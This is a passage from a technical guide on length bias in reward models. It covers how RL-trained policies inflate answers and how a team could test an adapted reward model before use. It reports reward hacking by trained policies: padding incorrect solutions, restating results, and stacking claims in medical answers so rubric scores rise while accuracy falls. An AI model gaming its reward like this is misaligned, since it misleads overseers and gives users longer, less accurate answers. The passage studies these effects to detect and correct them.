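A stronger correction led to longer solutions, and at full strength the incentive to shorten them became an incentive to lengthen them. After a similar correction, length still correlated negatively with the score among correct solutions (−0.26) but positively among incorrect ones (0.22), so padding an incorrect solution could raise its reward.

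The accuracy figures are noisy because the exam has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The runs also lasted between 87 and 257 steps, and those with stronger corrections lasted longer, which may explain some of the difference in response length. Even so, the change of direction is hard to attribute to anything but the reward.

In the run with the strongest correction, the added length consisted of solutions restating their own results. A typical solution stated its result 1.8 times at the start and 68 times by step 250. By the end, 97% of solutions reached the length limit. Accuracy fell as restatements increased, and it correlated more strongly with the number of restatements (−0.87) than with length (−0.51).

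With GRPO-style normalisation, more than 90% of solutions hit the limit from step 150, compared with step 231 for the PPO run. The researchers point out that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the length correction a larger share of the update. This supports the argument about scale, but the comparison uses only one run of each kind.

When the reward was 1 for any corrected score above a cut-off and 0 otherwise, length stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps. Once a response scored above the cut-off, adding or removing text earned no extra reward. This removed most of the incentive to change length, even though the critic had not changed.

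### The prompts matter too

Reinforcement learning against the same reward model can produce a policy that writes long or short answers, depending on the training prompts. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on different sets of 5,000 prompts. They used no KL penalty and took the reward from a general Skywork reward model, in the same family as those Puri and Prakash adapted. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval. The adjusted win rate estimates how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

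| Training prompts | Median answer length (tokens) | Raw win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 400 | 33.2% | 34.3% |
| Web questions, mostly scientific | 528 | 53.4% | 47.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | 665 | 68.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat | 729 | 68.8% | 61.2% |

Answers grew longer as the training prompts became more open-ended. The covariance formula could explain this, because length and score may be strongly related on a request for travel advice and hardly at all on an algebra problem. Yin and colleagues did not measure this relationship. If it holds for adapted reward models, the pharmacists' team should check length bias on the prompts it plans to train on. A check on short factual questions might miss a preference for longer answers that appears when users ask for explanations.

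The chat-trained policy's answers were only 9% longer than those of the untrained model, whose median was 668 tokens. But the untrained model had no instruction training and often failed to stop. On another test, a quarter of its answers ran to the length limit. A better comparison may be the policies trained with a program or a small model that checked final answers, which wrote about 435 tokens per answer.

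Much of the improvement was not due to length, since the adjusted win rate still rose from 34.3% to 61.2% across the four kinds of prompt. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, adjusting for length and formatting lowered the chat-trained policy's win rate only from 79.4% to 77.0%, still above the 62.8% scored by the policy trained on checked mathematics answers. Training against a good general reward model can therefore improve a policy in useful ways while also lengthening its answers.

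### How longer answers become worse answers

Each extra claim makes an answer more likely to contain a mistake, even if the policy's error rate per claim stays the same. If that rate is 3%, an answer with 10 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one mistake, and an answer with 28 claims has a 57% chance.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, saw this pattern in medical answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using a language model to score each answer against weighted criteria written for that question. They did not use a reward model trained on preferences. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, carried about 90% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried less than 9%.

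During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The policy met more of the criteria for what to include (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those for what to avoid (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Three frontier models rated answers from before and after training without seeing the criteria.

| Average rating, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
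| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The number of incorrect claims rose along with the total number of claims. As answers to a given question met more of the criteria for what to include, they tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with how many criteria the answers met (−0.01). This is consistent with the answers having more errors mainly because they made more claims.

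These are correlations, and the raters were language models told to score a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter accurate one. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. Still, the reward and the failure resemble what a team might get from preference pairs in which the more thorough answer usually won.

Increasing length can also use up some of the KL divergence allowed between the policy and the reference model, leaving less for improving quality. In the example with normal distributions, the best policy shifts quality and length in proportion to how much each contributes to the spread of the scores. Suppose the KL limit is 2. With the original spreads of 0.30 for quality and 0.10 for length, quality improves by 1.9 standard deviations and answers grow by 63 tokens. If compression reduces quality's spread to 0.10, quality improves by only 1.4 standard deviations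 and answers grow by 141 tokens. The policy still improves, but by less for the same KL divergence. This calculation ignores any harm from the extra words.

An evaluation that favours long answers, as the reward model does, can hide both problems. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained on chat prompts and one trained on an even mix of mathematics and chat prompts had almost the same raw win rate, but their length-adjusted win rates differed by seven points. The adjustment lowered the mixed-prompt policy's win rate more, even though its median answer was slightly shorter, so median length evidently doesn't capture everything the adjustment accounts for.

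The medical policy gives a clearer example. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested it on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. About three-quarters of the criteria's weight rewards the presence of content. The policy's score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 as its answers grew by two-thirds. But the three frontier models also rated its HealthBench answers without the criteria, and those ratings fell from 4.64 to 4.41 for overall quality and from 4.78 to 4.36 for factual correctness.

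## How can an adapted reward model be compared with a general one before it is used?

An adapted reward model can beat a general one on held-out domain pairs just by preferring longer answers, so overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between them. A team can detect this preference before training a policy. Puri and Prakash ran a broad benchmark on their adapted models, but the other useful tests were developed on general reward models. Those tests can be run on any model that scores answers, but their usefulness for adapted models is an inference.

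A comparison that takes account of length has five steps:

1. Score the same held-out domain pairs with the adapted model, the general model and a rule that always picks the longer answer.
2. Split each accuracy figure by whether the chosen answer is the longer one.
3. Put both models' scores on a common scale and regress the difference between them on length, formatting and tone.
4. Read the pairs on which the models disagree most.
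5. Run a broad benchmark to see what the adapted model has lost.

If these steps suggest that the adapted model favours longer answers, testing it on rewritten answers and collecting blind judgements from specialists can show whether it has learned a fault or a real preference in the domain.

### Accuracy, split by length

Suppose the pharmacists' team holds back 300 pairs whose prompts do not appear in the training data. The pharmacists chose the longer answer in 200 of them.

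| | Longer answer chosen (200 pairs) | Shorter answer chosen (100 pairs) | All pairs | Both groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model | 92% | 50% | 78% | 71% |
| General model | 74% | 62% | 70% | 68% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 0% | 67% | 50% |

The adapted model leads the general one by 8 points overall, but it is 18 points ahead on pairs where the longer answer won and 12 points behind on pairs where the shorter one did. When both groups count equally, its lead is 3 points. It picks the longer answer in 78% of pairs, compared with 62% for the general model and 67% for the pharmacists.

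Picking the answer with more words is right 67% of the time, so the adapted model is only 11 points better than a rule that uses no information about drugs. The rule's accuracy varies between data sets, so a team has to calculate it for its own pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate in which a language model told to prefer longer answers matched 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and 57.7% of those in PRISM. The rule would get about 65% on the unfiltered Reddit story pairs. If a team's specialists usually chose the shorter answer, the rule should pick that one instead.

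Even a perfect reward model would score lower on pairs won by the shorter answer if longer answers are better more often and some labels are wrong. If the longer answer is truly better in 70% of pairs and the pharmacists mislabel 10% of pairs at random, they would choose the shorter answer in 34% of pairs. About 21% of those choices would be mistakes, compared with 5% of the others, so a perfect model would score 79% where the shorter answer won and 95% where the longer one did. A gap of 16 points would therefore be no cause for concern. The general model's gap is 12 points, and the adapted model's is 42.

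### What explains the change in scores?

The split treats length as a yes-or-no matter and ignores other features of style. A regression can estimate how much each feature contributes to the difference between the models. Two models' raw scores aren't comparable, so the regression uses margins and divides each by its typical size:

$$\frac{m_A}{s_A} - \frac{m_G}{s_G} = a + b_1\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + b_2\,\Delta_{\text{format}} + b_3\,\Delta_{\text{tone}} + \text{error}$$

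Here $m_A$ and $m_G$ are the adapted and general models' margins on a pair, and $s_A$ and $s_G$ are the root mean squares of those margins over the test set. Each $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's value for a feature minus the rejected answer's.

Suppose the general model has a margin of 6 on some pair and a typical margin of 12, while the adapted model has a margin of 1.8 and a typical margin of 2. Dividing each margin by the model's typical margin gives 0.5 for the general model and 0.9 for the adapted one. The adapted model therefore has the larger scaled margin in favor of the chosen answer, although its raw margin is smaller.

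The intercept $a$ estimates how much adaptation strengthened the preference for chosen answers when the two answers match in style. If $a$ is close to zero and $b_1$ is 0.3 per 100 words, most of what the model learned is correlated with length. Uneven compression of the scores could produce the same result without any new reward for length, and would be equally concerning.

Simple counts are enough to start with. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers and the share of an answer's tokens that also appear in the prompt. Counting exclamation marks in Puri and Prakash's politeness data would have exposed the confound before training.

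The coefficients are correlations, so if longer answers contain more of the facts that pharmacists need, $b_1$ includes the effect of those facts. A length preference that both models share does not affect the coefficients. The next step is therefore to read some of the pairs.

Suppose the two models in the example disagree on 80 of the 300 pairs. The adapted model is right on 52 of these and the general model on 28, which gives the 8-point lead. The adapted model also picks the longer answer in 64 of the 80. A pharmacist could read the 50 pairs with the largest difference in scaled margins and note why one answer is better, without knowing which answer each model scored higher. If the reasons are mostly missed interactions and wrong doses, the team can count how often each model scored the sound answer higher. If the pharmacist often sees no real difference, the disagreements are probably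 about style.

### What did adaptation cost elsewhere?

Preference pairs from the domain can't show whether the adapted model has become worse at everything else. Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and guessing would score 25% on most of them. Puri and Prakash's results for RM-Llama show why the overall score isn't enough. Those results come from runs that rewarded harmful advice, so ordinary adaptation may reduce performance less.

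| Area (number of prompts) | Before adaptation | Harmful medical run | Harmful financial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (475) | 84.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Focus, or staying on topic (495) | 98.4% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| Mathematics (183) | 78.1% | 75.4% | 72.1% |
| Precise instructions (160) | 65.3% | 53.4% | 55.6% |
| Safety (450) | 96.3% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| Ties (102) | 80.5% | 83.1% | 81.3% |

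In the medical run, accuracy on precise instructions fell by 11.9 points, more than twice the drop in the average score. Prompts in that area set constraints that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u". A reward model that has become less accurate on such constraints may also be less accurate when a user asks for a one-sentence reply, although RewardBench 2 does not test that directly. The average gives each area equal weight, so the 102 prompts with several correct answers count as much as the 495 on staying on topic.

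Accuracy can stay high while margins shrink, so the team should also record the spread of each model's scores. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the average benchmark score and the quality of best-of-16 answers, but the benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well.

### Tests with rewritten answers

A team can separate the effects of length and content by changing one at a time. It might ask a language model to lengthen an answer about warfarin without adding any facts, then score both versions. It could also change a dose or remove a warning while keeping the word count the same. A good reward model's score should change a lot when the dose is changed and much less when the answer is padded.

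This is easy in mathematics because anyone can check that a lengthened answer is still correct. *One Bias After Another* used grade-school problems with concise and verbose versions of the correct answer, the verbose ones averaging 477 words. By its standard, length may affect the score, but verbosity alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. The pharmacists' team could apply the same standard by pairing a concise answer that gives the right dose with a padded one that gives the wrong dose.

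Rewriting often changes more than the person asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this by changing whether film reviews started with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each one to start with a consonant, and GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered the score by two points.

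The remedy is to rewrite each review twice and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to start with a vowel again, it still scored −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them gives an effect of zero. To test for length, one would lengthen a short answer, shorten the result again, and compare the two rewrites. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so specialists' time to check the rewrites is likely to be the main expense.

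The correction assumes that unintended changes are about equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the score does not depend on the feature under test. Changing length could easily violate the first assumption. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may add compliments and caveats, then remove them when asked to shorten it, so the measured effect of length would include tone. Adding words to short answers may also change the score by a different amount than cutting words from long ones, and the effect of adding words matters more for length inflation.

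Reber and colleagues found much smaller length effects in real reward models when they used double rewriting than when they compared the average scores of long and short answers. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such simple comparisons. A large length coefficient in the regression is therefore a reason to run a rewrite test, but is not enough to establish length bias.

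Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, used this kind of test to compare two reward models trained on the same 70,000 general preference pairs. One had ordinary training, and the other had an extra loss term that favoured answers closely tied to the prompt. They made three versions of preferred answers: a longer one with the same facts, a shortened version of that longer one, and a long one that drifted off topic.

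| Results on helpfulness questions, 9-billion-parameter models | Ordinary training | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Longer version against shortened version | 24.6% | 48.0% |
| On-topic version against off-topic version | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy on the original RewardBench | 83.2% | 86.8% |

Lu and colleagues do not state which version counts as correct in the length test. If it is the shortened one, the ordinary model preferred the longer version about 75% of the time. In either case, the other model's score of 48% means it had almost no preference, which is how they interpret it. The two models, neither of which was an adapted reward model, differ by 23 points on this test but by less than 4 on the benchmark.

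One printed example, an answer to why the Kardashians are famous, shows how hard it is to isolate a single feature. The longer version, at about 170 words against 110 for the shortened one, is also more grandiose, with phrases such as "undeniably emerged". The off-topic version is about 40% longer than the on-topic one, so a reward model that favors length might choose it for that reason and not because it failed to detect the change of topic.

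### What if the domain really does want longer answers?

The main objection to all these tests is that teams adapt reward models to change their rankings, so an adapted model should disagree with the general one. Some of the specialists' preferences may well involve length. A ward pharmacist may want two lines, while someone writing instructions for a patient may need two pages.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026) built *Long-form RewardBench* to test reward models on long answers. The chosen answers average 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741. They argue that this need not be a bias towards verbosity, because detail matters in long answers. However, the gap varies with how they labelled the pairs. Where language models judged quality, chosen answers were between 33% and 55% longer on average, but in reasoning, where only the correctness of the solution counted, they were 5% longer. This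 could be because the judges favoured length or because detail matters more in open-ended writing than in mathematics, and the lengths alone aren't enough to tell which.

Treating every preference for length as a fault also causes errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which balancing the training data by length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

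Blind judgements on pairs of similar length can show whether the adapted model has learned something besides length. Scoring takes little compute, so the team can run both models on thousands of unlabelled pairs and look for 100 where the models disagree and the answers differ in length by less than 10%. Pharmacists who did not label the training data then pick the better answer in each pair without seeing the scores. If they agree with the adapted model 65 times, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 74%, so the model has probably learned part of their standard. If they agree with it 50 times, it is no better than the general model on these pairs. Formatting and tone can still differ, so the team should match those too or include them in the analysis.

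A second set of pairs can test whether specialists want the extra words. Each pair has the same facts at two lengths, and the team compares how often the pharmacists prefer the longer version with how often each model scores it higher. If the rates are 60% for the pharmacists, 55% for the general model and 85% for the adapted model, the pharmacists mildly prefer longer answers and the adapted model greatly exaggerates that preference. If the pharmacists' rate is also 85%, the adapted model reflects their preference.

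*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applied this comparison to general reward models, using rewritten answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. The mismatch between the models' preferences and people's was above 50% for vague answers and jargon, but about 15% for structured answers such as lists. A reward model's preference for jargon therefore mostly doesn't reflect what readers want, though its preference for lists may.

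The team should also include lengths that the training data did not contain, such as 600 words, to see whether the adapted model's preference levels off where the pharmacists' does.

### Could the general model just be told what the domain wants?

The right length and style also depend on the request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models change their rankings when users state different preferences. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each answer was then paired with a new prompt written to suit it. In one case, a terse, formal answer about armed robbery was paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy answer with a request for an explanation at a community workshop for teenagers.

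General reward models managed this only partly. The best of 24 model configurations, the same RM-Qwen that Puri and Prakash adapted, preferred the suitable answer in 70.0% of pairwise comparisons (chance is 50%), and RM-Llama did so in 68.0%. RM-Qwen ranked the suitable answer first of the four 49.2% of the time (chance is 25%), and a far larger language model acting as judge did only slightly better, at 49.3%. RM-Qwen's rankings also varied with the wording of the request, and it put all four answers in the same order for three paraphrases only 58% of the time.

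The team could therefore include a third candidate, the general model with the pharmacists' standard written into the prompt. This takes almost no extra work, and if it does as well as the adapted model, there is no need to adapt. Zhou and Li's results suggest that a prompt alone often won't be enough. However, their prompts and answers are synthetic, and conciseness varies along with other traits, so their test doesn't isolate length.

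The same design can test an adapted model. The team writes a short and a long answer to one question, then has the model score both under two prompts, one asking for a quick reply and the other for a full explanation. A model that scores the long answer higher both times has probably learned to reward length itself. A model that passes could still produce a poor policy. The rankings in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test built on individual users' preferences, correlated at only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, although the benchmark did better than two earlier tests.

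### How many test pairs are enough?

Both models score the same pairs, so only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If $d$ is the share of pairs on which they disagree and $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy, the standard error of the difference with $n$ pairs is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

In the example, $d$ is 80 out of 300, or 0.27, and $\delta$ is 0.08. The table shows what the same rates would give with 100 and 500 test pairs. Each margin of error is half the width of a 95% confidence interval.

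| | 100 pairs | 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error for the adapted model's 78% accuracy | ±8 points | ±4 points |
| Margin of error for its 50% accuracy where the shorter answer won | ±17 points | ±8 points |
| Margin of error for the 8-point overall lead | ±10 points | ±4.5 points |
| Margin of error for the 3-point lead with both groups weighted equally | ±10.5 points | ±5 points |
| Smallest true overall difference the test would detect 80% of the time | 14 points | 6.5 points |

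With 100 pairs, the team could not rule out that the 8-point lead is due to chance. With 500 it could, but the 3-point lead would still be uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference between the equally weighted scores, the team would need about 2,500 pairs, more than twice as many as it used for training. It may need even more, because pairs labelled by the same person are not fully independent.

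Rewrite tests need far fewer pairs because the effect they measure is larger. If a reward model scores the padded version higher in 75 of 100 pairs with the same facts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 83%, well above the 50% expected if padding had no effect.

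## What can a comparison with a general reward model miss?

A general reward model also has biases, so when it disagrees with an adapted model, either may be wrong. Fixed test pairs also leave out the answers a policy writes after training, where a reward model's errors cause harm. A team can partly address both problems by using the adapted model to select among answers from real policies and having specialists judge the selections blind. The experiments behind this advice used general reward models or judges trained from ordinary language models, so applying their results to adapted reward models is an inference.

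### The general model can be biased in either direction

*One Bias After Another* ran five reward models on the mathematics problems described earlier. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all the solutions and expanded each concise correct one into the verbose version. The incorrect solutions were about as long as the concise ones. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

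| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose correct solution, after a linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| RM-Qwen | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| RM-Llama | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute Llama | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The oldest model did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths. It reached 83.7% with verbose solutions only because it rewarded length. The four newer models lost between 7 and 25 points when the correct solution was verbose, so they often preferred a shorter wrong one. The researchers suggest that the newer models' developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Some of the drop could also come from mistakes introduced during the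 rewriting.

If the general model has been overcorrected for length, an adapted model that rewards length more may be accurate. In the earlier regression example, the adapted model gave 0.3 more per 100 words than the general one. Suppose the pharmacists' own preference for length is worth 0.1 per 100 words. The regression would give the same 0.3 whether the general model's coefficient was −0.2 and the adapted model's was 0.1, which is correct, or the general model's was 0.1 and the adapted model's was 0.4, which is four times the pharmacists' preference.

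The direction of a general model's bias may also depend on the prompts. On RewardBench 2, the scores of all five models rose with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.61), but these correlations don't control for quality, so they don't measure length bias. Still, a model that penalises long solutions in arithmetic won't necessarily penalise long advice about drugs, so the team has to run the check in its own domain.

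The general model may misjudge expressions of uncertainty as well as length. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points across four sets of questions. A pharmacist may want such caution where the evidence on an interaction is thin, and an adapted model that has learned to accept it would be right to disagree with the general model.

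*Reward Bias Substitution* cites an audit that tested RM-Llama on answers rewritten at the same length. Of 17 candidate features, RM-Llama rewarded 10 that a frontier language model disfavored, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words.

### Which biases can a linear correction remove?

The last column of the table comes from removing the length direction, mentioned earlier, from the reward model's final-layer activation. To find it, the researchers subtracted the average activation for concise correct solutions from the average for verbose ones and scaled the difference to a length of 1. If this direction is $p$ and a new answer's activation is $h$, the corrected activation is

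$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The score head then takes $h'$ as input instead of $h$. This removes everything the activation contains along that direction, including anything unrelated to length.

The correction recovered 10 of the 14 points that RM-Qwen lost on verbose solutions, but only 2 of the 7.5 points that RM-Llama lost. A similar correction brought the average penalty for hedging close to zero. Another reduced some models' preference for options in a particular position in a list.

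The method failed to fix the reward models' tendency to favor agreement with the user. When a wrong suggestion from the user was added to questions on which a model had preferred the correct answer, the model switched to the wrong answer in 24% (RM-Qwen) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. On one test of general knowledge, removing the agreement direction from the Allen Institute model lowered this rate from 50% to 36%. But on questions that the model had got wrong without a suggestion, its acceptance of a correct suggestion fell from 83% to 37%, so the direction evidently carried useful information as well as a bias toward agreement.

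Reward models also respond to the style of particular language models. To measure this, the researchers scored 4,800 answers to real user requests and calculated each answer's probability under ten language models. An answer counted as closer to one model's style if it was more probable under that model than under the others. Correlations between this closeness and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Squaring those suggests that closeness to one language model's style can account for 4% to 16% of the variation in score ranks.

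The researchers think this sensitivity may come from public preference data, where a few families of language models wrote many of the answers. They expect a simple correction to fail because style and content are so hard to separate. For the pharmacists' team, some disagreements between the general and adapted models may therefore depend on which language model wrote the answer. Splitting the results by the source of each answer would help show this.

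### Why can't fixed test pairs settle the matter?

Suppose a team corrects a reward model so that length no longer affects its scores on the test pairs. The correction may improve the policy, but optimisation may also push harder on another feature, such as how confident the answers sound. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated on fixed test pairs can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the team knows the true quality of every answer in the pairs.

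The argument goes as follows.

1. Let a reward model's score be the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. People care only about quality. The correction subtracts length, leaving confidence plus quality.
2. Any score on the test pairs depends only on the pairs and on the reward model before and after the correction. Accuracy, correlation with length and agreement with true quality are all scores of this kind.
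3. Four teams now use the corrected model with four different reference policies. The policies differ in whether their longer answers tend to be more or less confident, and better or worse.
4. Rewarding length also shifts every feature that goes with length in the policy's answers, as the covariance formula implies. Removing the reward for length undoes those shifts. If a policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, it becomes more confident after the correction.

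The table shows this for $\beta = 1$. It uses the proof's example with one sign reversed, so that confidence rises as length falls. In every row, the policy's average length falls by one standard deviation.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real correction |
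| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias moved elsewhere |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four teams have the same reward model and the same test pairs, so their test results are identical. A correction can also leave both confidence and quality unchanged, which happens here if both correlations are zero.

The theorem has an exception when the test answers come from the reference policy. The team can then weight each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what the optimised policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours answers that the reference policy almost never produces.

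The proof concerns a deliberate correction for one feature, but it relies only on the scores having changed. The same reasoning should therefore apply when narrow fine-tuning changes them.

A second theorem shows that a team can tell the outcomes apart if it knows how true quality and every other spurious feature changed between the policies trained before and after the correction. In practice nobody has a complete list of spurious features, so a team can rule out side effects only among the features it measured.

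### A length penalty that cost accuracy

The same researchers looked for such a side effect in ordinary training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against RM-Llama for 600 steps, with a KL weight of 0.02 and answers capped at 256 tokens. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each score for every 100 tokens in the answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 12 runs in total.

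| Average over four seeds | Untrained | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

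The strongest penalty shortened answers by 17%, as intended, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by 4. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, so a team that tracked only length and multiple-choice scores would have called the penalty a success. The policy trained without a penalty stayed close to the untrained model on all of these measures, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

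The loss of accuracy is better established than its cause. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, mostly because accuracy fell. The researchers argue that RM-Llama rewards confident wording and that the penalty discouraged hedging, but they did not measure whether rewards for confidence drove the change. The 95% interval for the 41% figure is wide, from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one policy and one general reward model.

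Flattery showed no clear trend across the three penalty levels. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policies changed it to a wrong one 58% to 65% of the time.

### Published corrections have the same gap

Best-of-N sampling revealed similar problems in two published corrections. The one in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* fits a curve to scores and lengths across many prompts, then subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval prompts, this reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 in the same five reward models. Those correlations pool answers to different prompts, but best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. RM-Qwen's correlation changed from 0.07 to −0.14, so a weak bias toward long answers became a stronger bias toward short ones.

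The change also affected which answers were selected. After the correction, the answers RM-Qwen selected won only 48.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with its earlier selections. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the answers selected by the Allen Institute model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The linear correction from *One Bias After Another* did better. It improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models, but the rate for the Allen Institute model was 46.2%.

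*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, quality falls in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appears only in the new tests. Another 12 report a better policy but do not report enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 do not measure the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the policy's answers, although a length penalty is likely to affect it. The corrections may still have worked, but the published evidence can't show that they did so without side effects.

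### Do more accurate judges train better policies?

Accuracy on fixed test pairs partly predicts the policy's performance. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment with ten reward models trained on increasingly noisy labels, in which accuracy correlated with results from best-of-N (0.75) and PPO (0.61). In another experiment it cites, the most accurate of four reward models produced the weakest policy, but the policies' average scores differed by only 1.2 points and each came from a single run.

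In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested the question in creative writing, using the LitBench story pairs. Their judges were language models that read two stories and named the better one. Some were trained with supervised learning to answer immediately, and others were trained with GRPO to reason first. All started from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters rather than from general reward models.

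The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 LitBench pairs. It agreed with Reddit's voters on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used its labels on other story pairs to train the smaller judges, and later used it to rate the policies' stories. To train a policy, they sampled two new stories for each prompt, had a smaller judge choose between them, and updated the policy with DPO.

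At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference judge more often on fixed pairs. But judges that answered directly produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average advantage was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which usually corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. The 95% interval for the advantage was above zero in five of the eight settings.

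Longer training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

Highly rated writing could still be mannered. In one of the settings where the direct judge did better, 94% of its policy's stories at the peak rating opened with the same line. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs written by many different people couldn't reveal this fault, because those pairs would never contain it.

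The result depends heavily on the reference judge. Like the more successful judges, it was a Qwen3 model that answered directly after supervised training, and it may have favoured policies trained by judges with similar preferences. Raychev and colleagues checked 80 pairs of stories with a different judge, also from the Qwen3 family. This second judge chose the direct judges' policies in 42 of the 80 pairs, close to an even split. The experiment shows that rankings on fixed pairs can reverse under one particular reference judge, but it doesn't show that human readers would agree with the new order.

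### A light test on policy outputs

The pharmacists' team can test its adapted model before a full training run. For each of 200 realistic prompts, it would generate 16 answers from each of two policies with different base models, such as one Llama and one Qwen. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends at least two policies because the same reward model can help one and harm another, as in the theorem. The team would then compare the answer the adapted model scores highest in each set of 16 with a random answer from the same set.

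The general model scores both answers, and pharmacists choose between them without knowing which is which. A script counts words. A language model that had no part in training either reward model rates both answers for confidence and flattery.

Picking the best of 16 answers by the adapted model's score raises that score by about 1.77 standard deviations even if the scores are pure noise, so the rise doesn't show that the model has learned anything. The general model's score for the picked answers is more informative. As with length earlier, it rises by 1.77 standard deviations times a correlation, in this case between the two models' scores on that policy's answers, so it stays flat if the scores are uncorrelated.

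| General score of the picks | Pharmacists' blind choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Prefer the picks | The adapted model finds better answers |
| Rises | No preference | Both models reward the same fault |
| Flat or falling | Prefer the picks | The adapted model has learned part of the pharmacists' standard that the general model lacks |
| Flat or falling | No preference, or prefer the random answers | The adapted model rewards a fault of its own |

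If the adapted score rises while the general score stays flat, that is a warning but not proof of a fault. When the picked answers are much longer and the general model penalises length, the penalty may cancel out a real gain in content. Comparing the picked answers with random answers of similar length would help to separate the length penalty from any gain in content.

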